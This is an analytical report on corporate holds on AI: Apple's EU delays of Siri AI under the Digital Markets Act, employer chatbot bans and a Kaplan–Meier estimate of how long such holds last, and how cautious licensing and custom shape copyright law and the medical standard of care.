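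Apple Intelligence came to EU iPhones in April 2025, about five months after its American release. The Digital Markets Act had not changed in that time, and Apple had not visibly rebuilt the product to comply with it. The update added French, German, Italian and Spanish, among other languages, so many Europeans would have had little use for the earlier version.

iPhone Mirroring has taken much longer. Apple officials told the French site Numerama in 2025 that the company simply didn't know what the DMA would require of it, according to AppleInsider. heise online's *iOS and macOS 26* notes that Brussels had by then specified in detail which functions Apple had to open to other companies. Apple may still have been unsure about functions that weren't on the list, such as mirroring itself.

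### Siri AI

The largest case of 2026 is Siri AI, a new version of Apple's voice assistant. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (8 June 2026) that it would not offer Siri AI on EU iPhones and iPads and had no timeline for doing so. EU customers don't get the Apple Watch version either, because it needs an iPhone with Siri AI. They can use Siri AI on Macs and Apple's Vision Pro headset.

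Apple said the European Commission's reading of the Digital Markets Act would force it to let any rival assistant read and send messages, make purchases and act inside other apps. It pointed out that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, meant to give rival assistants the same abilities safely. It offered to launch Siri AI and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

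The Commission disputed this account the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. Tsai (2026), a blog on Apple software, makes much the same point. The intermediary didn't exist yet, and Apple wanted to launch on a promise to build it, though its own App Store doesn't approve apps that break its rules and promise to comply later.

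Both sides therefore agree that Apple asked for a head start and didn't get it, but they disagree about whether security justified one. Legal uncertainty explains Apple's refusal only to the extent that Apple doesn't know which safeguards the Commission would accept. If the DMA plainly requires equal access from the first day, Apple is turning down terms it understands.

The Commission partly answered that question on 16 July, when it told Google how to open Android to rival AI assistants. By the Commission's count, the decision covers 11 features. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), it is more flexible than the April draft and lets Google require certification before rivals can use five of the most restricted features. The decision binds only Google, but Apple could see from it that the Commission would accept some safeguards run by the phone's own maker. After July,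 the delay was therefore less likely to be due to uncertainty about the rules and more likely to be due to the time needed to build a compliant system.

Apple's tone has softened since June. Tim Cook, then its chief executive, spoke to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, at the end of that month, but The Next Web's *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* reported that they had agreed only to keep talking. In August, Apple (2026) announced new App Store terms that settled a separate dispute with the Commission. Apple released Siri AI outside the EU in mid-September. By October it was saying that it worked "constructively" with the EU, according to Schwuchow's (2026) *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*. Apple did not put its new home tablet, the HomeView, on sale in the EU.

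The launch also excluded China, according to *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026). But companies generally need the Chinese government's clearance to offer generative AI to the public, so a company without clearance is simply complying with the law when it withholds such features there.

### Caution or pressure

Critics have suspected since 2024 that Apple withholds features to get weaker rules. PocketGamer.biz's *EU* reported that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, saw the first delay as a "stunning" declaration that Apple was disabling competition. Jan Penfrat of the digital rights coalition EDRi called the Siri AI delay "very much a lobbying tactic" in *Apple blames DMA for delaying Siri AI in Europe*. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman suspects that Apple is counting on unhappy customers to pressure the Commission, though van Genabith (2026)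 stresses in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* that this is Gurman's own assessment.

Another, simpler explanation is commercial. iDrop News' *Apple Confirms EU Digital Markets Act Is Blocking New iPhone Features* points out that Apple has to open a feature to competitors only once it offers that feature in the EU. Google launched Gemini on European Android phones, and the Commission then ordered it to share the functions Gemini uses. Apple avoids that work and competition as long as it withholds the feature from the EU. It would have this reason to wait even if the law were perfectly clear and Apple had no hope of changing it.

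The easiest evidence to find about companies' motives is that they lobbied while withholding features. Meta organised an open letter calling for clearer European decisions on AI training data, and published it six days before releasing the first Llama models that excluded the EU. Apple (2025) warned that European delays would continue, and that same month the company asked the Commission to repeal the DMA. This evidence doesn't prove much, because a company that honestly found a law unworkable would also complain about it.

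In April 2026, a senior Apple official said some iPhone features might not reach Europe unless the EU resolved Apple's request to involve privacy regulators in decisions under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) (Newman, 2026, *Apple's iPhone features in EU depend on privacy watchdogs' DMA involvement*). This condition is close to an open threat, but it is also roughly what a company would ask for if it truly feared that opening its phones would expose people's data.

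Apple has mostly withheld only features that the DMA covers, as would be expected if the law explains its decisions. The DMA applies to the iPhone but has not so far applied to the Mac, because the Mac sells less, according to heise online's *iPhone mirroring on the Mac*. EU customers can use Siri AI on the Mac but not on the iPhone. This is an even cleaner comparison than Ring's, since the same person may own both devices. It shows that the DMA matters a great deal to Apple's decision, but not why, because a company trying to discredit the law would also withhold features only where it applied.

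Apple released Siri AI on European Macs, which it would have had little reason to do if it was withholding the feature from other devices only because it wasn't ready. This counts against mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), which suggests that Siri AI was unfinished and that Apple blamed the EU while it worked on missing languages such as German. The HomeView's absence is harder to explain. The DMA could account for it if the HomeView depends on an iPhone, as the Watch does, but Apple's fine print doesn't give a reason.

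Google added privacy controls before launching Bard, and Apple said it had done extra engineering to bring Live Translation into line with the DMA, so both delays look like compliance work. The Apple Intelligence delay supports the critics better, because neither the law nor the product's openness to rivals had visibly changed by the time it launched. The best evidence will come when Apple releases Siri AI in the EU, which mobiFlip expects in spring 2027. If Apple launches it then with working access for rival assistants, its account of the delay will look much more credible. If it launches without that access, and the Commission hasn't changed its position, it will be hard to believe that the security problem ever prevented a launch.

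A company can also be both unsure of the law and keen to change it, especially when it can negotiate. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* criticises the Commission for settling DMA disputes with Meta and Apple through talks that outsiders can't properly examine. If such talks determine what the law requires, a company can't learn the requirements from the statute, and it has good reason to bring something to bargain with. mobiFlip thinks the App Store settlement probably cleared the way for Siri AI. The settlement's terms have nothing to do with voice assistants, so if that guess is right, Siri AI was at least partly a bargaining chip.

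Any pressure has achieved little so far. Some Apple users sent politicians death threats over Siri AI, according to the Financial Times, cited in Lellouche (2026), *Apple et la Commission européenne reprennent les discussions pour lancer Siri AI*. The European Commission still refused the exemption.

### What the people left out lose

Nobody seems to have measured how much users lose from these particular delays. Many may lose little. A German speaker who wanted Siri AI in German couldn't have had it in 2026 anyway, and an iPhone owner in the EU can install ChatGPT or Gemini, though neither can control the phone as Siri AI does. Losing remote screen control is a nuisance for anyone who helps an elderly parent with a phone.

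Developers may lose more. Apple said in June that developers in the EU could not test or use the new Siri AI features in their iPhone apps. A Dutch company that sells mostly to Americans therefore can't prepare its app for these features, while its American competitors can. The Llama licence put European start-ups at a similar disadvantage.

The closest measurements of the effect of losing access come from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023 after the privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI was complying with an order, but users lost access just as they do when a company withholds a feature by choice. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the coding output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered, while more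 Italians used tools to bypass the block.

Their later study, of more than 36,000 programmers, had more mixed results. Without ChatGPT, experienced Italian programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but inexperienced ones briefly produced more and better code. ChatGPT made many more mistakes in early 2023 than current chatbots do, so losing access to a good AI system in 2026 would probably harm a programmer's work more.

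## How long holds last and what ends them

Italians lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, but many office workers elsewhere lost it for much longer because their employers banned it. These employer bans are the best-known holds that ended, and they were common enough for surveys to count.

### The chatbot bans of 2023

JPMorgan had restricted ChatGPT across the bank by February 2023. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan reins in workers' use of ChatGPT* (2023) attributed the restriction to normal controls on outside software, not to any particular incident. NBC DFW later quoted Teresa Heitsenrether, who leads the bank's adoption of AI, as saying of the bank's data, "we don't want it being used to train the model".

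Just over a month after a Samsung engineer reportedly uploaded sensitive data to ChatGPT, the company banned generative AI in the division that makes its phones and home appliances. It told staff on 28 April, according to Kim (2023), in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. Samsung called the ban temporary but warned employees in an internal memo that they could lose their jobs for misusing the tools, as Gordon (2023) reported in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*.

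In May, Apple restricted some workers' use of ChatGPT for the same reason and asked them not to use GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant owned by Microsoft (Fortune (2023)). Apple was developing similar technology, according to Inquirer Technology's *Apple restricts use of OpenAI's ChatGPT for employees* (2023), so it had another reason to keep its work off other companies' servers.

The bans are holds only in a loose sense, because none of the three was waiting for a court or a legislature. The law was still a background concern. A company can lose legal protection for a trade secret if it doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it secret, and in 2023 it was unclear how a judge would treat secrets that staff had pasted into a chatbot. But a company could deal with most of this risk by buying or building a safer product, as some hospitals did.

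JPMorgan built its own tool, LLM Suite, which gives staff access to language models without exposing the bank's data. About 50,000 of the bank's 240,000 employees had it by July 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The bank says the tool reached 200,000 users within eight months of its release that summer, partly because employees wanted it (JPMorganChase, *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of the Year” by American Banker*, 2025).

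Apple reportedly gave staff an internal chatbot called Enchanté in November 2025. It runs on Apple's machines or private servers and offers Claude and Gemini as well as Apple's own models, according to MacRumors' *Apple Employees Using 'Enchanté' Internal AI Chatbot to Speed Up Work* (2026). It doesn't include OpenAI's models, according to heise's *Enchanté*. Apple doesn't appear to have said that staff may use the public version of ChatGPT again.

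Samsung's hold lasted longest. Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* that its device division allowed ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude from 12 June 2026. Nine days later, OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that all of Samsung's staff in Korea, and the device division's staff worldwide, would get ChatGPT Enterprise, which has data protection and lets an employer control who uses it.

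Samsung could have bought something like this as early as August 2023, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, but it encouraged staff to use Gauss, its in-house system, instead. According to Nam, the change followed a call from Samsung's chairman to speed up the use of AI, and the head of the device division said it would make the business more competitive. The security problem had probably been solvable for nearly three years by then, so Samsung seems to have changed course because it had come to think it was losing more by staying out.

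### Fewer bans, and staff who ignored them

In a survey described in Cisco's *More than 1 in 4 Organizations Banned Use of GenAI* (2024), 27% of 2,600 privacy and security professionals said their organisation had banned generative AI for the time being. Partial limits were much more common, with 63% reporting rules on what data staff could enter and 61% reporting rules on which tools they could use.

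Cisco (2026) reports a steep fall in the next surveys, from 28% for 2025 to 7% for 2026. The later figure comes from more than 5,200 people who answered in September 2025. Cisco's chart labels these figures as covering both outright bans and limits on data entry, but they probably cover bans alone, because 28% is very close to the earlier figure for bans and far below the 63% for data limits.

Bans were about as rare in Germany by spring 2026. ZEW's *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI* reports a survey of around 1,500 companies in March and April. Only 4% of firms in the information economy and 8% of manufacturers prohibited generative AI, while almost 60% and 30% respectively provided it to their staff. Many of the rest had no clear rule and tolerated it.

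If Cisco's samples are comparable, about three-quarters of the bans had ended by September 2025, but Apple and Samsung still had theirs. Famous employers may have kept their bans longer than others, perhaps because they had more secrets to lose and could afford to build their own tools.

Many staff used chatbots without permission in the meantime. In Cisco's 2024 survey, 48% of respondents admitted entering non-public company information into generative AI tools. MIT's Project NANDA found workers using personal chatbot accounts for their jobs at more than 90% of companies, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions (Fortune (2025)). The 90% figure is a share of companies, so it can include companies where most staff never open a chatbot.

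Surveys of employees give a better idea of how many people do this. In a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 US employees, 59% used AI tools their company had not approved, rising to 93% among executives and senior managers, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. Lenovo found a lower rate when it surveyed 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 (HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*). Between a fifth and a third used AI outside the control of their IT department (Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*).

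Neither survey was limited to workplaces with a ban, so many of these people may have broken no rule. But an employer can't expect strict enforcement from managers who use unapproved tools themselves. A ban that staff ignore may also be worse for confidentiality than no ban, because a personal account lacks the protections an employer could have bought. Cisco concluded that blanket bans seem hard to enforce.

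### Thirteen holds compared

The table lists the three employers' holds alongside ten from other trades. Lengths are differences between calendar months, so each may be off by a month. A plus sign marks a hold with no known end. If the latest evidence that a hold was in force dates from before December 2026, the count stops at the date of that evidence.

| Hold | Start | Stated trigger | Has it happened? | End or latest known state | Months | What ended it |
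|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, face recognition for police | June 2020 | Rules from Congress | No | In force, no review date | 78+ | |
| Microsoft, face recognition for US police | June 2020 | National law | No | In force | 78+ | |
| Facebook, naming people in photos | Nov 2021 | Clear rules, no event named | No | Not restored; new version in development | 61+ | |
| Getty, AI-made submissions | Sept 2022 | Answers on rights, no event named | Partly | In force in 2025 | 28+ | |
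| JPMorgan, staff chatbots | Feb 2023 | None | | July 2024 | 17 | Safer product |
| Samsung devices, staff chatbots | April 2023 | Its own security measures | Yes | June 2026 | 38 | Competition |
| Apple, staff chatbots | May 2023 | None | | Nov 2025 | 30 | Safer product |
| Springer Nature, AI images | June 2023 | Legal issues resolved | No | In force Nov 2026, legal reason removed | 41+ | |
| Valve, AI art on Steam | June 2023 | Change in law and policy | No | Jan 2024 | 7 | Disclosure |
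| Meta AI in the EU | June 2024 | Permission to train on local data | Partly | March 2025 | 9 | Conditions |
| Apple Intelligence on EU iPhones | June 2024 | Clarity on the DMA | No | April 2025 | 10 | Quiet lapse |
| iPhone Mirroring in the EU | June 2024 | Clarity on the DMA | Partly | Absent in April 2026 | 22+ | |
| Siri AI on EU iPhones | June 2026 | Agreement on the DMA | Partly | Absent in Dec 2026 | 6+ | |

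Insurers' exclusions are left out because they have no stated trigger for ending and are reviewed at each renewal. Hospitals' chatbot blocks are left out because few have a published end date. The EU delays of Google's Bard (two months) and Apple's Live Translation (three months) are left out because they seem to have been for compliance work.

### Five kinds of ending

None of the six finished holds ended because the law was settled. The hold on Meta's AI assistant came closest, because regulators had partly clarified the law before its launch, but Meta had also cut the product down to avoid the legal question.

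That makes Valve's hold a better example of one that gave way to disclosure or conditions, where the company allows the use but adds limits or paperwork that make the remaining risk bearable. Valve replaced proof of rights with a disclosure form. It apologised to developers for taking so long and said it would revisit the decision as the law progressed (Kerr, 2024, *Valve welcomes AI games onto Steam*).

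Other holds end when a licensed or indemnified product becomes available, so that a contract or a private system deals with the risk. JPMorgan and Apple fit here, although they needed control over their data more than a promise to pay damages. Such a product doesn't always end a hold. Getty, for example, kept its ban despite having its own licensed generator.

Competition ends a hold when staying out starts to harm a company more than the legal risk does. This is hard to prove because companies seldom admit that they gave in to competition. Samsung came close to admitting it. Safer products had been on sale for years, so their availability can't explain why Samsung waited until 2026. Samsung could still be grouped with JPMorgan and Apple, because it probably wouldn't have allowed the public version of ChatGPT.

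In a quiet lapse, the company drops the restriction without explaining what became of the legal problem. Apple, for example, brought Apple Intelligence to EU iPhones under the same law it had blamed for the delay. Quiet lapses may be the most common ending, even though they have only one row in the table. A small firm that unblocks a website doesn't announce it, and often nobody outside the firm knew about the block.

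### Counting the holds that haven't ended

The six finished holds lasted 18.5 months on average, with a median of 13.5 months. Both figures understate how long holds last because they leave out holds that are still in place, such as Amazon's, which has lasted 78 months so far.

Including the other seven holds at their current lengths raises the median to 28 months. That is still too low, because Siri AI's absence from European iPhones is counted as only six months even though that hold hasn't ended.

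Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They commonly use the Kaplan–Meier method, which draws information from unfinished cases without guessing when they will end. For each month in which a hold ended, the method calculates what share of the holds observed for at least that long lasted through the month. Multiplying these shares up to a given month gives an estimate of the proportion of holds still in force at the end of it.

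Valve's hold was the first to end, in month 7. Siri AI had dropped out of the count at month 6, leaving twelve holds, so the proportion still in force after Valve's ended was 11/12, or 92%. The Meta AI hold ended in month 9, when eleven holds remained, so the proportion fell to 11/12 × 10/11, or 83%.

| Month | Holds observed that long | Hold that ended | Estimated share still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
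| 7 | 12 | Valve | 92% |
| 9 | 11 | Meta AI | 83% |
| 10 | 10 | Apple Intelligence | 75% |
| 17 | 9 | JPMorgan | 67% |
| 30 | 6 | Apple staff | 56% |
| 38 | 5 | Samsung | 44% |

The share of holds still in place first falls below half in month 38, so the median hold lasts 38 months, nearly three times the estimate from finished holds alone.

This median is shaky. If Apple still bars its staff from outside chatbots in December 2026, and that counts as the same hold, more than half of the holds are still in force when the table ends, so the median can't be calculated. Adding Bard and Live Translation would lower the median to 30 months. Amazon and Microsoft announced their restrictions a day apart in response to the same events, so counting them separately overstates how much evidence the table provides.

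The choice of cases is another problem that better arithmetic can't fix. All thirteen involve companies or products famous enough for journalists to follow, and a hold that lasts for years is more likely to attract attention than one that a small publisher drops after a month. The employer surveys suggest that ordinary bans ended sooner than the famous ones, so 38 months is probably too long for a typical company, even if it is about right for these thirteen.

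### Whether clearer law ends a hold

All six holds that have ended did so before the legal question behind them was fully settled. A company can lift a hold without waiting for the law, even if it has said that it will wait.

It is harder to tell whether clear law alone would end a hold. The law became partly clearer in four of the cases, but only Meta AI's hold has ended. Getty learned more about who owns AI pictures, but this gave it another reason to refuse them. Apple got more detail on what the DMA requires but still withheld iPhone Mirroring and Siri AI. Springer Nature's ban has outlasted the legal reason given on its guidance page.

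But no court, legislature or regulator has yet delivered in full what any of these companies was waiting for, so the table can't show what would happen if one did. Microsoft's hold would be the best test, because the company is waiting for a national law on police face recognition, and it would be clear to anyone when one passed.

The pattern is clearer without the three employers. The holds involving Valve, Meta AI and Apple Intelligence all ended within ten months. Six others have lasted longer, and none of those is known to have ended. A hold that lasts more than a year may be becoming ordinary policy, or the companies with the hardest legal problems may just take the longest.

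Holds differ in length partly because some companies can resolve the problem themselves. Valve could rewrite a form and Meta could launch with less data, but Amazon can't pass a federal law. Cost matters too, since Valve was turning away games it could have sold, while Amazon seems to have given up very little police business. Amazon's hold is both hard to resolve and cheap to keep, so its length can't show which factor matters more.

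## How private caution becomes custom and law

Companies that are waiting for the law can influence it, because judges and regulators often look at what businesses normally do. If enough companies buy licences for AI training, a court may decide that training requires one. If most hospitals refuse to use a kind of AI, a jury may consider a hospital careless for using it. If companies invent a label or a consent form, a regulator may accept it as the right way to comply.

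### How a cautious licence can widen copyright

Gibson illustrates doctrinal feedback with an example that runs over four years. In the first year, someone wants to use a small part of a copyrighted work in a new one. There is no established market in licences for this kind of use, and the user has an 80% chance of winning on fair use. Unwilling to accept a 20% chance of losing, the user buys a licence. Others do the same, and by the third year there is an active market in these licences.

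In the fourth year, a court has to decide whether the same kind of use is fair. The most important question is usually how the use affects the market for the original. The owner can now point to lost licence fees, so the user's chance of winning has fallen to about 20%. Uses that once seemed perfectly safe now look doubtful too. Gibson, revisiting the theory in *Rights Accretion Redux* (2020), puts their chance at about 80%, the same as the first kind of use had at the start of the example. Cautious users start to buy licences for those as well.

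The owner can also raise the price. Suppose losing in court would cost the user $5m. A user who cares only about expected cost will pay up to $1m for a licence if the chance of losing is 20%, and up to $4m if it is 80%, provided the project is worth that much. An owner could sell licences cheaply until it is too late to argue fair use, and then charge more. Gibson suspects, without having studied it, that this may be why university libraries pay so much more for digital licences than they used to.

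The reasoning is circular, since an owner has lost a fee only if the user had to pay one, and that is what the court must decide. Courts try to avoid this problem by counting only lost fees from markets that exist or that owners are likely to develop. In 1994, a New York appeals court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because companies could buy permission through a clearing house. A dissenting judge objected that "the market will not crystallize unless courts reject the fair use argument". Two years later, another appeals court ruled against a Michigan copy shop that sold course readings without paying publishers. Its competitors paid, and the publishers used those payments as evidence of a market.

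Gibson expected the effect to be strongest where outsiders can easily spot the copying and a project has to satisfy several cautious businesses, as in film. The film *Tarnation* reportedly cost $218 to make and needed another $230,000 in licence fees before a distributor would take it. He expected a weaker effect in software, where companies usually keep their code secret. AI training has features of both, because the large developers have plenty of money to pay damages but outsiders usually can't see which works a model learned from. This secrecy may be one reason so many developers trained first and bought licences later.

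He now thinks he exaggerated the importance of risk aversion in his theory, because even a company indifferent to risk often has good reason to buy a licence. As a consultant, he has advised clients to pay in cases he was fairly confident they would win, knowing that this contributed to the process he had criticised.

In 2005, documentary-makers agreed on a statement of best practices in fair use and persuaded their insurers to accept it. Other groups, including journalists and librarians, later wrote similar codes. These codes are evidence against another of Gibson's assumptions, that users could not cooperate to stop the process because anyone who refuses to pay is in a weak position when everyone else pays.

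The licensed product that a cautious company sells may affect copyright law more than its ban does. When Getty refuses AI-generated pictures, nobody buys a training licence, so the ban creates no evidence of a market for training pictures. But Getty also promised its contributors a share of the revenue from its own generator, and a photographer who sues another developer can cite that promise as evidence that such a market exists.

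### Whether lost training fees count

American judges and officials have disagreed about whether a developer that trains without a licence harms a market that copyright protects.

| Date | Who decided or advised | Do lost training fees count against fair use? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Trial judge in the Ross case | Yes, even if the market is only potential |
| May 2025 | US Copyright Office | Yes, where licensing is feasible |
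| June 2025 | Judge Alsup in the Anthropic case | No |
| June 2025 | Judge Chhabria in the Meta case | No |
| September 2026 | Appeal court in the Ross case | Yes, for Westlaw's headnotes |

Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge in the Ross case, changed his mind about market harm. In 2023 he left that question to a jury, partly because he was unsure whether Thomson Reuters intended to license its headnotes for AI training, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. In 2025 he held that harm to a potential market for training data was enough.

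In June 2026, Ross's lawyer told judges on the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, that there was no market for a single headnote. One of the judges asked about the market for AI training (Third Circuit transcript, 2026). Fifteen law professors had already argued in *Brief for Amici Curiae* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025) that the loss of training licences was a real harm and that a court could count it without circular reasoning.

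The appeal court agreed with Thomson Reuters, finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). Thomson Reuters was training its own AI products on the headnotes, and the court held that the lack of licences to other companies did not prove there was no market.

The title of Mills's article overstates the ruling. Market effect is only one of the four fair use factors, and Ross also lost because it used the headnotes to build a direct competitor to Westlaw. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out before the hearing that this competition was more direct than in the cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

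The Ross case is also a poor example of doctrinal feedback. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Ross asked for a licence and Thomson Reuters refused to sell one. The court therefore protected a market that cautious buyers had not created. If courts count licence fees that no one has yet paid, copyright can expand without the licence purchases that Gibson's theory requires.

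In a pre-publication report on AI training released in May 2025, the Copyright Office wrote that lost licensing fees weigh against fair use where licensing options exist or are likely to be feasible. Where developers face insurmountable barriers to licensing, it wrote, there is no functioning market to harm. On this view, each new training deal helps to show that licensing is feasible, which makes the next developer's fair use defence a little harder. The report does not bind judges, and the judges in the two California cases rejected its position on lost fees a month later.

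In the Anthropic case, Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to it. In the Meta case, Chhabria held that courts should not count the licence fees a copyright owner loses when a use is transformative. He reasoned that counting them would let the owner win on market harm every time.

The California judges and the Ross court may disagree less than they appear to in the table. Alsup and Chhabria both found training highly transformative, while the appeal court found that Ross had much the same purpose as Westlaw. Doctrinal feedback may therefore stop once a judge finds a use transformative. The federal appeals court in New York took that approach in 2006, when it held that an owner cannot block transformative uses merely by starting to sell licences for them. Judge Stein, who is hearing the OpenAI suits there,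 must follow both that decision and the earlier one against Texaco, so his ruling may depend largely on whether he thinks a chatbot has a different purpose from a newspaper.

Some developers seem to have recognised that buying a licence could hurt them later. Writers who sued Meta filed internal messages in court, and in one an engineering director warned that if the company licensed a single book, it could not rely on its fair use strategy. Meta had explored deals with publishers before it used pirated books. Gibson's theory predicts that companies will buy licences to be safe, but a company that understands the theory has a reason not to start buying them.

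A licence is also weaker evidence than it seems that the law requires permission to train, because developers often pay for more than that permission. A deal with a newspaper may include access to its archive and the right to show extracts in a chatbot's answers. *When Fair Use Fails* (2025), a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, notes that content producers are increasingly restricting access to their material even though fair use law has not changed. A developer that pays to get past a paywall hasn't admitted that training would otherwise be unlawful.

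The paper's remedy is a fallback licensing scheme based on the compulsory licences used in music. It would apply only to valuable training material whose producer would otherwise withdraw it, and only after voluntary licensing had failed. Producers could always opt out. Gibson prefers to change how courts use licences as evidence. He notes that judges in patent cases are more sceptical of such evidence, and that a buyer can state in the contract that it does not believe it needs the licence.

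Settlements could have a similar effect on prices. According to Mills, lawyers in later cases already cite Anthropic's settlement of roughly $3,000 a book as a benchmark for damages. That settlement was over pirated copies, so it is weak evidence of the price of a licence to train on a book that a developer has bought.

Google scanned millions of library books without permission for Google Books and first tried to settle the resulting dispute with a licensing scheme. A judge rejected the settlement, and Google went on to win on fair use. Gibson thinks that if the judge had approved the settlement, other companies might have been unable to argue fair use or get the same deal.

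The best evidence against doctrinal feedback as a general account of copyright comes from legislatures in Britain and Singapore, which did not treat the existence of licences as proof that the law should require them. In early 2014, the academic publisher Elsevier was offering researchers licences to analyse its articles by computer. That June, a British law allowed people with lawful access to works to copy them for computer analysis in non-commercial research, and made contract terms that forbid such copying unenforceable. Singapore passed a broader exception in 2021 that also covers commercial analysis.

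### Companies that take the risk

In *Risk Taking and Rights Balancing in Intellectual Property Law*, Asay (2019) argues that bold companies can offset the effects of cautious ones. Start-ups exist to try something new, and their founders often underestimate risk. Large companies also sometimes take legal risks when the possible gains are large enough. When these companies let disputes go to court instead of buying licences, they give judges the chance to set limits on copyright.

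Gibson doubted that such companies would matter much, because people who rely on fair use tend to keep quiet about it while owners advertise every licence they sell. AI developers also kept quiet about their training data, but owners sued them anyway. Those lawsuits gave Alsup and Chhabria the opportunity to rule that training can be fair use.

A more recent example is UpCodes, which runs a searchable online database of building codes. It published copyrighted technical standards from the standards body ASTM because governments had made them part of the law. In April 2026, the Third Circuit refused to stop UpCodes. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc* reports that the court thought the company was likely to win on fair use. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes the result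 to ASTM's failure to prove that UpCodes was taking over its market.

Five months later, the same court ruled against Ross, another start-up that had copied without a licence. Copyright owners now have a helpful appellate precedent because Ross took the risk and lost. Asay is right that risk-takers get legal questions into court, but they can't control how courts decide them, and a weak case may help copyright owners more than years of cautious licensing.

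The lawsuit may also put the company out of business before the courts settle the question. Ross shut down in early 2021, more than five years before the appeal ruling, saying that the case had made it impossible to raise money. Asay acknowledges that many companies choose to license once an owner sues. Suno trained its song generator without permission from the record companies, but in November 2025 it settled with one of them, Warner Music, and agreed to introduce licensed models.

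### Whether copyright is falling into disuse

Moldawer (2026), in *The Time Is Out of Joint*, argues that generative AI is making copyright obsolete through what she calls "digital desuetude". Desuetude is the lapse of a legal rule that people have long ignored and officials have long failed to enforce. In her view, mass copying matters more than cautious licensing, and copyright is shrinking in practice even if the statutes stay the same.

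A rule normally takes a long time to lapse through disuse, a process called desuetude. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone said that a custom was binding only if nobody could remember or trace its beginning, and Moldawer treats desuetude as the reverse of how a custom forms. She thinks AI changes too quickly for the usual timescale to work. She compares the law to the lamplighter in *The Little Prince*, who has to light and put out his lamp every minute because his planet spins faster each year and nobody has changed his orders.

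The argument is more convincing for companies that use AI models than for those that develop them. Game makers disclose AI content in about half of new games on Steam, and hardly any of them can know whose pictures their tools were trained on. Copyright owners are unlikely to sue them all. But owners have sued most of the leading model developers, won damages in Munich and obtained $1.5bn from Anthropic, so they have not let their rights fall into disuse. Moldawer also notes that English and American law do not generally recognise desuetude, so a defendant could not rely on it just because everyone else was copying too.

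### When common practice becomes the standard of care

In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed weather warnings that had led other tugs to take shelter. The tugs' owner argued that few companies supplied their tugs with radios. But radios were cheap and would have saved the barges, and Judge Learned Hand ruled in 1932 that common practice was no excuse, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

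*The T.J. Hooper* limits the protection that a common AI ban could give. If every hospital refused a tool that clearly prevented deaths at low cost, a jury could still find them all careless. Suppose software costs $20 a scan and a missed brain bleed causes $500,000 of harm. Before counting the cost of false alarms, the software breaks even if it catches one extra bleed in every 25,000 scans. Refusing it looks hard to defend if it catches one in 1,000, which prevents $500 of harm per scan, but sensible if it catches one in 100,000, which prevents only $5.

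Courts have traditionally protected doctors more than tug owners by letting the medical profession's customs define proper care. A well-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Washington Supreme Court held two eye doctors liable for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, even though the profession did not routinely test people under 40.

When courts defer to custom, caution can raise the standard for everyone. *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* (Gibson, 2008) describes a doctor who is nearly certain that a swollen lymph node is only infected, but orders an unnecessary ultrasound in case a jury later disagrees. If enough doctors do this, the ultrasound becomes part of normal care, and a doctor who wants a margin of safety against lawsuits has to order a biopsy as well.

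His main real-world example is electronic monitoring of a baby's heart during labour. Hospitals adopted it widely, partly from fear of lawsuits, and it became part of the expected standard of care. Randomised trials have since found that continuous monitoring leads to more caesareans without a clear reduction in infant deaths or cerebral palsy, although it does reduce seizures in newborns. AI could become standard in the same way. If doctors started running every scan through AI software mainly to protect themselves, a doctor who didn't could look careless even if the software had little medical value.

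But Gibson's cycle needs courts that follow custom closely, and fewer now do. Peters (2024) writes that many states have abandoned the custom-based standard for doctors and that others ignore it in practice. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, adopted a "reasonable physician" standard in 2024. Under that standard, custom informs the standard of care but does not determine it, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. In states that take this approach, a jury could reject a pointless scan or a ban on AI even if the practice were universal.

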